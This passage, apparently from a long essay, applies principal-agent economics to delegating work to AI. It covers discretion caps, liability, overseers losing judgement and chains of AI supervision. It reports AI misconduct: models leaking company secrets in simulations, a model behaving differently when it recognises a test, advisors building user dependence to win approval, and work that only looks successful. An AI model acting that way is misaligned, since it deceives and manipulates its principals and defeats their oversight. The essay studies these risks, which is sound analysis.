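| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.160 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

According to the ally principle in political science, principals give more discretion to agents whose aims are closer to their own. So the better developers become at aligning AI, the more authority each principal should hand over to it. This is good advice for a single office, but if every office follows it, people end up making very few decisions, which is the process Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

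### What the principal needs to know

The office in this example knows the system's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* studies the case where the principal doesn't know the agent's bias. It finds that a principal who is sufficiently averse to large errors should set the same cap for all agents, instead of offering different terms to get them to reveal their preferences.

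Suppose the repair system is equally likely to have a bias of 0 or 0.4. The best single cap is then about 0.72, stricter than the best cap of 0.8 for a known bias of 0.2, even though the average bias is the same. The loss rises from 0.029 to 0.044. Uncertainty about an AI system's aims is therefore a reason to give it less discretion, even if those aims are fine on average.

The office may also have no idea which circumstances will arise, for instance because it is using AI for work nobody has done before. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a principal who wants to limit her loss in the worst case. It proves that if the bias is at most 0.5, no fixed set of permitted actions beats full discretion by this standard. In the repair example, the loss under full discretion is at most 0.04. The cap of 0.8 does no better, because the loss under it is also 0.04 when θ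 is 1.

Randomly varying what the agent may do can help. The best rule in He and colleagues' model always permits a low default action, never permits the actions just above it, and sometimes lets the agent choose freely from a range above that gap. Because of the gap, the agent leaves the default only when it would like to go much higher. With a bias of 0.5, this rule cuts the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. With a bias of 0.2, the loss falls only from 0.040 to 0.039, which seems too small a gain to justify the trouble.

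Limits on discretion fail with some agents. A system that always wants to spend as much as possible will choose the top of any range, so its knowledge of θ is wasted. The office's best option is then to set the cap at 0.5, and its loss returns to 0.083. Systems that pursue a single number, such as sales or clicks, could behave like this. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) recommends that such agents instead make a proposal, which the principal either accepts or rejects in favor of an outside option.

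One benefit of discretion may not carry over to AI. Ball and Gao consider an agent who has to work to find out θ. Discretion gives him a reason to do that work, because he can use what he learns. Under certain conditions, the principal even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, since she loses less by ruling out the choice he would make if he stayed ignorant. This assumes that the agent dislikes doing research. If an AI system doesn't mind it, the principal has no reason to want any bias.

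The shopping experiments are some evidence that caps work on AI. Asking for the cheapest option didn't reliably stop models from steering wealthy users towards expensive ones. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though again not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Withholding financial information also removed most of the gap, but withholding employment information sometimes widened it, because the models could still infer wealth from other details.

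### Trusting an agent with every problem or only some

A cap controls one decision. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann and colleagues ask when a principal should trust an agent with any decision that might come up, and show that this requires nearly perfect alignment. Once the principal learned the agent's beliefs and values, she would have to agree with its ranking of every pair of actions. If she disagreed about even one pair, she could face that choice and regret delegating it.

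The requirements are much weaker if the principal delegates only some kinds of problem. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, so opening it gains her 2 on average. Bob knows one amount that isn't in the box. If he wanted what Alice wants, delegating to him would gain her 2.33 on average. But half the time he overvalues every box by 4, and the rest of the time he undervalues it by 3, so delegating would gain her only about 1.92. Bob's knowledge adds 0.33 to her average gain and his misalignment reduces it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself. If Bob knew slightly more or made slightly smaller errors, she should delegate.

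An agent may also have options that its principal lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call its reach. Suppose Alice is equally likely to face any of three boxes, worth 2, 0 and −1.67 on average. She leaves the last one closed, so she can expect 0.67. Bob has access to two more boxes, worth 2.5 and 5. If he is equally likely to face any of the five and decides exactly as Alice would, he can expect 1.9. Alice would therefore gain from delegating to him for any fee below 1.23. Reach can also lead to worse outcomes, because an agent with more options can run into more dangerous ones.

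A society could delegate nearly everything to AI without anyone deciding that AI was trustworthy enough for that. The tax office delegates audits, the bank delegates loans and the hospital delegates scheduling, each after a sound calculation about its own problems. If those calculations are right and the problems are independent, the gains add up. But if all three use similar models, the models could fail together, and each institution has assumed that it could turn to the others when something went wrong.

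Herrmann and colleagues suggest that a principal could learn from experience when to delegate, by comparing the results of delegating with those of deciding for herself. They acknowledge that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. Unlike a bank making a thousand small loans, a government can't learn by repeatedly giving AI control over its army.

### Who pays for the damage

People who aren't paid to behave well may still fear being sued. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when somebody can't pay for the harm he causes. For a person with $30,000, an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 is no worse than one that makes him liable for $30,000.

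Suppose an accident does $100,000 of damage, and precautions costing $2,000 reduce its probability from 10 to 5 percent. The precautions are worthwhile because they prevent an expected $5,000 of damage. Under strict liability, the injurer pays whether or not he was careful. Somebody who can pay in full will then take the precautions, but somebody with only $30,000 will not, because they save him just 5 percent of that, or $1,500. Under a negligence rule, the injurer pays only if he was careless, so the same person will spend the $2,000 to avoid an expected payment of $3,000.

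An AI agent that owns nothing is an extreme case, since neither rule gives it any reason to be careful. Legal duties don't give it one either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the law has to place the duty on somebody else.

One reply is that the company behind the agent has a great deal to lose. *Data Governance* argues that courts will probably treat an AI agent as an instrument of the deployer, the organisation that uses it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal claims against the developer: product liability, which makes it pay for harm from a defective design, and unjust enrichment, which makes it give up profits earned unfairly at others' expense. Both should encourage developers to build safer products. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal also remains morally answerable for what her agent does, even if she wasn't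 at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions.

This reply is convincing for many ordinary accidents. A company that pays for its agent's mistakes has a reason to prevent them, as it would its own, by limiting the agent's discretion and keeping records. But the law could still fail to make the company pay.

Negligence is hard to prove if nobody could have foreseen the harm, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that harm from AI agents may be difficult to predict. A developer might also argue that a user caused the damage by getting around the model's safeguards, though it would have to prove who the user was and what he did. Vladeck, a legal scholar, argued in 2014 that advanced AI undermines the usual principal-agent assumptions so thoroughly that strict liability may be the only stable solution. *Acting with AI* (2026) agrees with him about the problem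 but would prefer courts to reconstruct how the person and the system planned the action together. It adds that missing evidence shouldn't count as neutral if the company controlled the records. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive.

Companies can also be unable to pay. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. A small firm that runs a powerful AI agent is in much the same position.

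The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, because those with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If the person with $30,000 insured himself for $100,000, 70% of his premium would cover losses he would never have paid. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve precautions when insurers can observe them and to weaken them when insurers can't. Insurers of AI agents would therefore need access to a company's tests and records. Requiring minimum assets is an alternative, but it may keep poorer firms out of useful activities.

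Liability deals best with the danger Armstrong raised, of an agent that betrays its principal or harms someone else and gets away with it. It does much less about gradual disempowerment. A court can award damages for a crashed car or an unfair loan decision. A citizen whose government no longer needs her work or cooperation has also suffered a loss, but she can't easily show that anyone wronged her, and every company involved may have obeyed the law.

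### When nobody can refuse

An agent that can't leave has no outside option, so the principal no longer has to meet the first condition in the bonus example, which was to offer terms the agent would accept. In agency theory, having one fewer condition to satisfy can only help her.

People other than the principal may be worse off when AI replaces human agents. The soldier in the earlier example, who refused to fire on protesters, protected people who had no contract with him. Employees who resign or report wrongdoing can do the same. Suppose an organisation can carry out an illegal plan only if 50 employees know about it, and each has a 3 percent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one reports it is 78 percent. If AI takes over most of the work and only 5 people have to know, the probability falls to 14 percent. Suppose also that the head of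 the organisation would gain 10 from the plan and lose 20 if it were exposed. The expected loss from exposure falls from 15.6 to 2.8, which is less than the gain, so the plan is now worth the risk to him.

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Goldsmith interviews the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who expects AI to considerably strengthen an American president's control over the government. Presidents can dismiss senior officials, but they can't supervise the government's roughly three million civilian employees. Rozenshtein recalls Harry Truman's prediction that his successor Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders and nothing would happen.

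Rozenshtein imagines an AI "oracle" trained on the president's speeches and public statements, which officials would have to consult before adopting a policy. White House staff would show the president a sample of its decisions and use his reactions to correct it. AI could also make many individual decisions directly. He says it wouldn't be difficult even now to have a model score every asylum application, and one president could adjust it to reject everybody while another could adjust it to be generous.

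Rozenshtein describes the president's difficulty as "a principal-agent problem all the way down", since each layer of officials relies on the next. His argument requires only that AI follow the president's wishes more closely than human officials do, even if it isn't perfectly aligned. He thinks making a president even 10 percent more powerful would matter a great deal.

Goldsmith doubts that anyone could train a system on preferences as unstable as a president's, or that the government is competent enough to build it within three to five years. He also asks what would happen to deliberation, in which officials raise facts the president doesn't know. He suggests that a sensible president might prefer several oracles trained on the judgment of trusted lower-level experts. He thinks, and Rozenshtein agrees, that this would strengthen presidential control more than a single oracle would.

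It also isn't obvious that presidents should have less control. Goldsmith points out that voters elect the president, not the bureaucracy, and that an official who quietly ignores an order may be protecting the public or just frustrating a policy it voted for. Rozenshtein's answer is to imagine the same power in the hands of the other party. This is a good answer because officials' refusal matters mainly in the rare cases when somebody gives a terrible order, though it makes government slower and less responsive in ordinary times.

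Developers could try to build refusal into AI. Rozenshtein mentions law-following AI, which would refuse to act unlawfully, just as current models decline some requests. He notes that nobody is sure how to build it or how far Congress could require it in the president's systems. It also wouldn't cover orders that are harmful but legal, which a human official can resign over.

A developer that builds in broader refusal also has to trust the AI's judgment about when to disobey. In Anthropic's simulations, models sometimes leaked their company's secrets. Many people would have approved if the company had been hiding a crime, but every mistake about when to disobey makes the system less reliable for principals who have done nothing wrong.

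### Giving AI systems pay or rights

One way to address AI agents' lack of a stake is to give them something to lose. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a speculative proposal for AI agents that trade on a blockchain, would have them post cryptocurrency as collateral against any damage they cause. The AI-run companies proposed in *How to Count AIs* would also have property to lose.

Collateral could solve Armstrong's version of the bonus example, where the agent can keep the 100 it produces and disappear. If a agent that steals always gets caught and loses its deposit, a deposit of 75 is enough, because an honest agent keeps the 75 and gets its bonus of 25, which together equal the 100 it could steal. If it gets caught only half the time, the deposit has to be 150, which is more than the task is worth.

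A deposit deters the agent only if the agent cares about losing it. If it doesn't, the money can still compensate victims, and whoever put it up has a reason to supervise the agent. The deposit is then another form of liability for a human sponsor. *The Agent Economy* proposes moving away from sponsor liability over time, because sponsors would keep tight control of their agents. Anyone worried about gradual disempowerment would count that control as an advantage.

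Developers could also try to make AI systems want pay. That would give principals back an incentive they know how to use, but it would also bring back rents, which would revive Christiano's worry that AI systems could become rich enough to compete with people. A right to refuse work would carry a similar risk because it would give AI systems bargaining power, which they may not use for the same purposes as people would.

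Whether AI systems deserve such rights for their own sake is a separate moral question. Paying AI systems is a poor way to protect human workers. In the bonus example, a human worker costs the principal 20 on average and an AI system costs 5 to run. A law requiring the principal to pay the system another 15 would remove her reason to replace the worker. A tax of 15 on using the system would have the same effect, and the government could give the money to people.

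## Overseers who lose the ability to judge the work

Bonuses, fines, caps and deposits only work if somebody can tell good work from bad. In the bonus example, the principal can't see the agent's effort, but she always knows whether the task succeeded, which many principals don't. A patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether she needed it, and a minister who acts on a thirty-year forecast will have left office before anyone knows whether it was right.

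A principal who can't see what the agent does can often pay for results instead. This works badly if she can see the results but can't judge them. She may have lost the ability to judge them because she handed over the work and stopped practising. Agency theorists have studied hidden action at length, and economists who study doctors and car mechanics know a good deal about customers who can't judge what they bought. Both groups have said much less about customers who forget how to judge, which is the case that matters most for gradual disempowerment.

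### What misjudging results costs

Suppose the principal in the bonus example recognises a success or a failure correctly with probability a, and has to pay before she finds out whether she was right. An agent that works succeeds 80 percent of the time. She therefore sees a success with probability 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a), since she also mistakes some failures for successes. If the agent shirks, she sees a success with probability 0.4a + 0.6(1 − a). Working improves the agent's chance of a bonus by the difference, 0.4(2a − 1), and this improvement has to be worth the 10 that effort costs. The lowest workable bonus is therefore

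25 / (2a − 1).

| Principal's accuracy | Lowest workable bonus | Expected pay | Agent's rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 31.3 | 23.1 | 13.1 | 56.9 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 47.5 |
| 0.7 | 62.5 | 38.8 | 28.8 | 41.3 |
| 0.6 | 125 | 70 | 60 | 10 |

At an accuracy of about 0.69 she keeps 40, the same as if she paid nothing and let the agent shirk. Below that level, she keeps more by paying nothing than by inducing effort. At 0.5 her judgment is no more accurate than a coin toss, so no bonus can induce effort.

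These losses stay fairly modest only if the principal knows how accurate she is. A principal who misjudges one result in four can still keep 47.5, and she can always keep 40 by paying nothing. But if she believes she is never wrong and offers a bonus of 25 when her accuracy is really 0.75, the agent will shirk, because it would need 50 to make working worthwhile. It will still collect the bonus 45 percent of the time, which leaves her with 40 − 11.25 = 28.75. Company-law scholars call losses from a principal's own mistakes principal costs.

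The losses also stay modest because the worst thing the agent can do is shirk. In an earlier variation, the agent could spend 2 to produce a result that looked like success but did 200 in damage. Suppose the principal now knows about this danger, judges ordinary results perfectly, and sometimes spots the damage before she pays. With a bonus of 25, the agent earns on average 10 if it works and 25f − 2 if it causes the damage, where f is the probability that it fools her.

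If the agent fools the overseer 45 percent of the time, causing the damage earns it 9.25, less than doing the work, so it does the work and she keeps 60. If it fools her 50 percent of the time, causing the damage earns it 10.5, more than doing the work, so it causes the damage and she ends up 212.5 worse off than if she had never assigned the task. This slight decline in her judgement costs her more than 270. She could avoid the loss by cancelling the bonus, but only if she noticed the decline.

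AI systems mostly don't need a bonus, but human judgement still influences what they do, because developers train models partly on people's ratings and customers decide which systems to keep. In both cases, if the judge is right 75 percent of the time, an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time appears to be 20 percentage points better than one that succeeds 40 percent of the time, when the real gap is 40 points.

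### Services that buyers can't judge

In economics, a credence good is one where the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the common advice to ask a mechanic to put the old part in the boot of the car after replacing it. The customer can then check that the mechanic replaced the part, and perhaps that it was broken.

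A seller can exploit such a buyer by doing too little, by doing more than she needs, or by charging for work he didn't do. Surprisingly, the buyer's ignorance doesn't have to cost her anything. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that market prices can make sellers honest under three conditions:

- Customers are alike.
- A customer who has paid for a diagnosis goes ahead with the repair, because starting again elsewhere would cost too much.
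- Either she can verify which treatment she received, or the law makes the seller liable if the treatment was too little to solve her problem.

Suppose it costs a mechanic 20 to fit a new gasket and 200 to fit a new cooler. If he charges 70 for the gasket and 250 for the cooler, he makes 50 either way and has no reason to recommend the wrong one. The customer needs to know which part she got, but she doesn't need to know anything about coolers.

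The condition about verification or liability is the hardest to meet with AI. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that every earlier model of credence goods had assumed verification or liability, explicitly or implicitly. A company can verify that an AI system wrote a market forecast or a legal opinion. But if the harm from a bad one appears ten years later, or falls on people who never bought anything, the company can't prove that the work was inadequate, so the seller faces little risk of being held liable.

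Liability seems to protect buyers more than verifiability does, although in theory either one should be enough. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) tested that prediction in an experiment with 936 participants, reported in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Liability made a crucial difference, while verifiability had at best a minor effect, and letting sellers build a reputation had little influence.

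*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) simulated a similar market in which language models played both the experts and the customers. Every AI customer chose to buy when experts were liable, but not when they weren't. The experts mostly charged close to the monopoly price of 8, rather than the 5 expected under competition, and they overcharged for small problems unless they were instructed to dislike inequality. The customers still did better than if they had stayed out of the market. So liability can keep a market going when buyers can't judge what they buy, although the sellers may take much of the benefit. Liability is also the protection least suited to AI agents that own no property.

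Without such protections, how much customers know makes a large difference to how sellers treat them. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) reviews a field experiment in which research assistants took 348 taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took passengers who seemed new to the city on detours about twice as long as those for apparent locals. When passengers also seemed unfamiliar with the fares, the rate of overcharging rose from 6 to 22 percent. Life insurance agents in India gave better advice to customers who appeared to understand insurance. In Germany, people who seemed to know less about finance received worse financial advice.

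The proposed explanation for the German result is that a knowledgeable client has a better outside option. She could find a decent investment on her own, so the adviser has to give her good advice to keep her. Someone who relies on an adviser for years may lose that ability, and the adviser would then no longer have this reason to treat her well.

Half-remembered knowledge could be worse than none. In a field experiment on computer repairs, customers who offered a wrong guess about the fault paid about twice as much as those who offered a correct guess or none. A manager who used to know how the work was done, and still talks as if she knows, could be in a similar position.

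In the models and experiments on buyers' information that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, some buyers know more than others, and researchers study how sellers respond. But earlier purchases don't reduce what buyers know, so this research doesn't cover the loss of knowledge.

### Agents too useful to control

A principal can lose control even when she judges the agent's work perfectly. Abbott, Genschel and colleagues (2020), in *Competence versus control*, study governments and international bodies that govern through intermediaries. They think agency theorists put too much weight on what the intermediary knows and too little on its power. A competent intermediary is hard to control because the governor needs what it can provide and because it can cause trouble. If the governor chooses a weaker intermediary or restricts a strong one, it keeps more control but gets less done.

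The earlier example of an office that dismissed its staff and then couldn't do without its AI vendor fits this dilemma, because better monitoring wouldn't have stopped the vendor from raising its price. The dilemma depends on the agent's competence relative to the principal's, so it gets worse if the agent improves or the principal declines.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke and colleagues argue that relying on AI erodes an institution's expertise, which makes the arrangement harder to renegotiate or revoke. This goes beyond both the usual dilemma and the research on credence goods, because in their account delegation itself weakens the principal's ability to judge the work. They describe this process only qualitatively and don't estimate how fast it would happen.

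A survey experiment in Britain tested whether people care if officials lose the ability to oversee AI. Participants read about humans or AI handling tax, welfare benefits and bail decisions. When the description stressed efficiency, AI raised their trust in government but lowered their sense of control. When it stressed that officials couldn't understand the system's decisions, that the government couldn't easily go back, or that citizens couldn't challenge the outcome, both fell sharply. People evidently mind this loss when someone describes it to them, but an official whose expertise fades over ten years doesn't get such a description.

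### Skills that fade with delegation

The most direct evidence that using AI can weaken people's skills comes from colonoscopy. AI systems can analyze the video during the procedure and flag possible adenomas, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors who had started using such systems performed without them.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of procedures done without AI assistance at four Polish centres, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of procedures before and 22.4 percent after. The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true effect could be small. Exposure to AI was still associated with lower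 detection after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. It also covers only a few months in one country. Three months seems a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma, so the doctors may instead have become less attentive when no system was helping them. That would probably be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

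*Augmentation or erosion* found no other study with direct evidence on this. Researchers have begun to use stronger designs, including the prospective trial in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which covers doctors with different levels of experience. Experience matters because experienced doctors may lose skills they already have, while trainees who always work with AI may never acquire them.

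Even if the Polish result is right, hospitals may still have good reason to use AI. Suppose AI raises detection by 5 percentage points when it is on, but doctors who are used to it do 6 points worse when it is off. Patients benefit overall as long as it is on in more than 55 percent of procedures. But doctors need much the same skill to notice what the AI system has missed. A hospital could therefore detect more adenomas every year while its doctors became less able to tell whether the system was working properly.

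The bonus example can show why a sensible principal might let her ability to judge the work decline. Suppose her accuracy starts at 0.95, and its margin over chance (0.5) shrinks by 10% each year she doesn't practice.

| Years without practice | Accuracy | Lowest workable bonus | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 27.8 | 58.6 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 30.9 | 57.1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 42.3 | 51.3 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 64.5 | 40.2 |

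After nine years the overseer stops trying to induce effort. Her losses grow gradually, by no more than about 3 from one year to the next. Practice that kept her accuracy at 0.95 and cost 5 a year would have saved her only 1.5 in the first year and taken about five years to pay for itself. A manager who expects to change jobs in three years therefore has no financial reason to arrange the practice.

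Agency theory can describe this loss of judgement by adding one assumption to an ordinary agency model. But the option to decline a bad arrangement, which usually protects the principal in the theory, protects her less each year because she is losing the judgement she needs to recognise that the arrangement has become bad.

### Advice that people stop checking

People can also lose control to a system that only gives them advice. AI safety researchers have long considered "boxing", which means giving an AI system no means of acting except answering questions, so that the human can always ignore it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that the human can ignore any single answer but may not be able to ignore the system over a long relationship. He gives the example of a driver who asks an AI assistant for directions. The directions are usually right,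 so the driver stops checking them, and a year later he can't find the way alone.

In Oberman's model, a fraction ε of the user's behaviour follows the advice. After each round this fraction becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η measures how much the last message encouraged dependence and δ measures how quickly dependence fades. The advisor's reward is the user's approval. Users who already depend on the advisor question it less, so they approve more of the same answer. In each round the advisor can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent.

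In his numerical example, dependence doesn't fade. A dependence-building message lowers the advisor's approval by 0.1 in the round it is sent. If sent in the first round, it raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. The advisor values each round 5 percent less than the one before. If a session lasts 15 rounds and the system then forgets the user, the added approval is worth 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost, so the advisor does better not to build dependence. In a session of 16 rounds, it is worth 0.102, which is enough to make building dependence worthwhile. If the system never forgot the user, the advisor's best strategy with these numbers would be to build dependence for 64 rounds, until the user followed the advice about 47 percent of the time.

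The exact switch point of 16 rounds depends on the numbers chosen, and nobody has measured how much approval rises with dependence. But the model gives a good reason to test AI systems over long relationships, because the same system with the same reward behaves differently when it remembers its users for longer. A safety check at launch would correctly find that the advisor has little influence, but it would miss the influence the advisor gains through later messages.

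Oberman proves that two safeguards help. Wiping the system's memory often enough removes the incentive to build dependence. Setting a limit on the system's influence that the conversation can't change restricts how much more control the user can lose. Neither safeguard undoes harm that bad advice has already done, and both make good advice less useful, because it also relies on memory and influence.

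The model doesn't cover the loss of skill. Resetting the assistant might make the driver choose his own route again, but it wouldn't teach him the roads. Oberman also points out that any limit set by an institution depends on people who use AI advisors themselves. If the officials who enforce the limit have stopped checking the advice they get, the limit may not hold. His guarantee applies to one user and one advisor, while Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with a society of users and advisors.

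### Advice that people want to hear

Voters are also principals who struggle to judge results, and many now ask AI for political advice. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI system that has more information than the user and aims both to be accurate and to make the user feel well off. It therefore shifts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

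A user who knows that the system flatters her can correct for part of the distortion. If an adviser always makes her favoured policy sound one point better than it is, she can subtract a point and recover the truth. But the system in this model also responds less to the facts, so bad news and very bad news sound more alike, and she can't recover the lost difference. She therefore learns less than she would from a frank adviser. A user who doesn't notice the flattery mistakes the system's agreement for evidence.

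Egorov and Sonin also find that more knowledgeable users get more informative and less slanted advice. Combined with the colonoscopy result, this suggests a loop in which people who rely on AI come to know less and then get worse advice. However, Egorov and Sonin's model doesn't include that loss of knowledge.

An experiment gives some reason to doubt that flattery does so much harm. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 1,500 participants in 30 kinds of decision. The AI system flattered participants and offered more considerations in favour of whatever they were already inclined to do. Yet on average it moved their choices away from their initial leanings, and it made participants more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. Hardly any of the 249 experts surveyed alongside the experiment predicted that flattery would push people towards their initial leanings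 but that the AI would still move them away overall.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that people who lean one way have usually neglected some consideration on the other side. Even a brief mention of that consideration by the AI can affect them more than several arguments they already knew. Participants may also have discounted the flattery.

This is strong evidence that flattering advice can still be useful. It fits Egorov and Sonin's model, in which advice becomes less informative than it could be but not worthless. The experiment provides less evidence about Oberman's concern, because people who benefit from advice in a series of separate decisions may still stop checking it after a year, and its usefulness gives them more reason to stop.

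### More work than people can review

Overseers also need time to review the work. Baum and colleagues describe the head of a research group whose AI secretary answers, declines and forwards dozens of messages an hour. If it handles 40 messages an hour and she needs two minutes to review each one, she needs 80 minutes to review an hour of its work. She could answer many of the messages herself in that time.

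She could speed up, but her accuracy would probably suffer. Baum and colleagues note that monitoring is the hardest part of supervision to keep up, because attention drifts and unusual events start to look familiar. Or she could check a random 5 percent of messages in four minutes. Spot checks also make a human secretary more careful with every message, because any mistake might be caught. An AI system that isn't deterred by that risk will make mistakes at the same rate in the messages she doesn't check, so about 19 will go out for every one she finds.

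The EU's AI Act treats human oversight as a central safeguard for high-risk systems. A law can require a company to employ somebody to review an AI system's decisions, but it is harder to require that the reviewer has enough time and can still judge those decisions well. The reviewer could use a second AI system to help, but somebody would then have to judge that agent's work too.

Baum and colleagues think people should do less monitoring during the work and more before and after it. The research head would give the AI secretary values to follow, rules such as never discussing unpublished results, and conditions for when to ask her. Later she would inspect the records, including the system's reasons for its choices, and improve the rules. Managers have long supervised skilled employees like this. But a manager can also ask an employee whether he understands why a rule matters, and rely on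 what the employee has learned from colleagues and training. An AI secretary's answer is a less reliable guide to what it will do, so the research head has to spell out far more in advance.

This approach saves a lot of time and makes good use of what the principal knows about her own aims. It can still fail if she writes the wrong rules, if the system misinterprets or breaks them, or if she overlooks a problem in the records. Noticing such a problem takes the judgement she may lose by delegating.

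### Logs, replays and copies

In some ways, people can judge AI work more easily than human work. An office can store every message an AI system sends and every document it uses. It can also run the system again with one detail changed, which it can't do with an employee, who would remember the first time.

Testing an AI system is far cheaper than testing a human expert. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that researchers sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended some. Priyanshu and colleagues could repeat their shopping task 325,000 times while varying the user's wealth. A customer of a human financial adviser has no comparable way to find out what advice she would have received if she were poorer.

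Copies also make up for the weakness of spot checks. If the research head finds a mistake in one message and the developer manages to correct its cause, the correction applies to every copy of the system, whereas training one careless employee doesn't improve the others.

Repeated tests can compensate for poor judgement. To distinguish a system that succeeds 80 percent of the time from one that succeeds 40 percent of the time, a judge who is right 75 percent of the time needs nearly five times as many tests as a perfect judge to be equally sure. A judge who is right 60 percent of the time needs about 30 times as many. Running that many tests would be impractical for comparing two surgeons but may be feasible for comparing two AI systems, provided there are enough judges.

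Running more tests helps a judge choose between two systems only if her errors are random. Suppose the better system fails 20 percent of the time and she recognises every failure, while the worse one fails 60 percent of the time and she mistakes nine in ten of its failures for successes. The better system will appear to succeed 80 percent of the time and the worse one 94 percent. The more tests she runs, the more confidently she will choose the worse system. Training on human ratings could encourage failures that look like successes, because it rewards work that raters believe is good.

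A system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Opus 4 seemed to in Anthropic's blackmail scenario. Logs that include a model's written reasoning can also be misleading.

The case for optimism is therefore strongest where somebody can score the results reliably, for instance by running a program or checking an invoice. It is weaker for the goals Christiano worried about, such as helping a person decide how to vote, because nobody knows how to score the answers, however many times the task is replayed.

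Principals could also use AI to test themselves. A company can insert known mistakes into an AI system's work and count how many its reviewers catch. If they catch 30 out of 40, they spot about 75 percent of such mistakes, give or take 13 percentage points. Repeating the test every year would show whether the reviewers are getting worse. That would address the most expensive problem in the bonus example, where the principal didn't realise her judgement had declined. But the company can only insert mistakes that somebody there still knows how to recognise.

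## Chains of delegation and AI systems that supervise other AI systems

A manager whose reviewers can't keep up with an AI system's work can ask a second AI system to check it. The second system is then both her agent and the first system's supervisor, and she has to decide how far to trust its reports. Organisations have always depended on such chains of delegation, which can fail because the principal's wishes get lost as instructions are passed down, or because a supervisor sides with those it supervises.

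### From voters to officials, and from users to sub-agents

In 2000 the political scientist Kaare Strøm described parliamentary democracy as a chain of delegation. Voters delegate to legislators, legislators to a prime minister, the prime minister to the ministers who run departments, and ministers to officials. Accountability runs the other way. Ministers can discipline officials, the legislature can remove the government, and voters can dismiss legislators. In the ideal form of this chain, each agent answers to one principal, so each knows whose orders to follow.

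Somebody who asks an airline's AI assistant to rebook a trip also starts a chain of delegation. The airline (the deployer) wrote the assistant's instructions, and a developer had already trained the model to behave in certain ways. A coordinating agent may split the request between sub-agents, with one searching for flights and another handling the refund. The coordinating agent has to reconcile what the passenger, the airline and the developer want. The passenger can't hold the sub-agents to account, since they may exist for only a few seconds, so her main sanction is to choose another airline.

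### How losses compound

If each link in a chain of delegation preserves 95 percent of the principal's intent, about 77 percent remains after five links and 60 percent after ten. This loss can occur without anyone behaving badly, and each link would probably look fine if reviewed on its own.

The calculation assumes that nobody repairs the losses. If a check after each link recovers half of what that link lost, each link keeps 97.5 percent and ten links together keep 78 percent. An extra link can also add expertise. A health minister, for example, usually knows more about hospitals than the legislators do.

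Errors in a chain of delegation cause a larger loss when they point in the same direction. In the repair-fund example, an AI system that always overspent by 0.2 caused a loss of 0.04. Suppose the budget instead passes through five agents that each shift it by 0.04. If each shift is independently equally likely to be up or down, the shifts partly cancel and the average loss is 5 × 0.04² = 0.008. If all five agents shift it upwards, the total error is 0.2 and the loss is 0.04, five times as large. Five copies of one model are more likely to share a bias than five officials with different opinions, who may partly correct one another.

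The length of a chain depends partly on how many agents each supervisor can handle, which management researchers call the span of control. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, researchers at Google DeepMind consider it crucial to find out how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They don't give a number, because it depends on the task, the reliability of the agents and how much the principal values accuracy.

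Having each supervisor oversee more agents shortens the chain but gives each supervisor more to do. If everyone can supervise 10 agents, a person who wants 1,000 agents at work needs 110 supervisors in two layers, and her instructions pass through three links. If each link preserves 95 percent of her intent, about 86 percent reaches the agents. If everyone can supervise 32, she needs only one layer of supervisors and two links, which would preserve about 90 percent. But if the heavier load reduces each link to 90 percent, only 81 percent would reach the agents, less than with the longer chain.

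### What the AI system never learns

In the bonus example, the agent knows something that the principal doesn't. Kurz and colleagues point out that an AI system in wealth management can instead lack information that its principals have. The client tells the manager some of her circumstances, the manager turns these into instructions, and the AI system may know only what reaches it. Kurz and colleagues assume that the system has no interests of its own, so the difficulty is getting the principals' knowledge to the agent.

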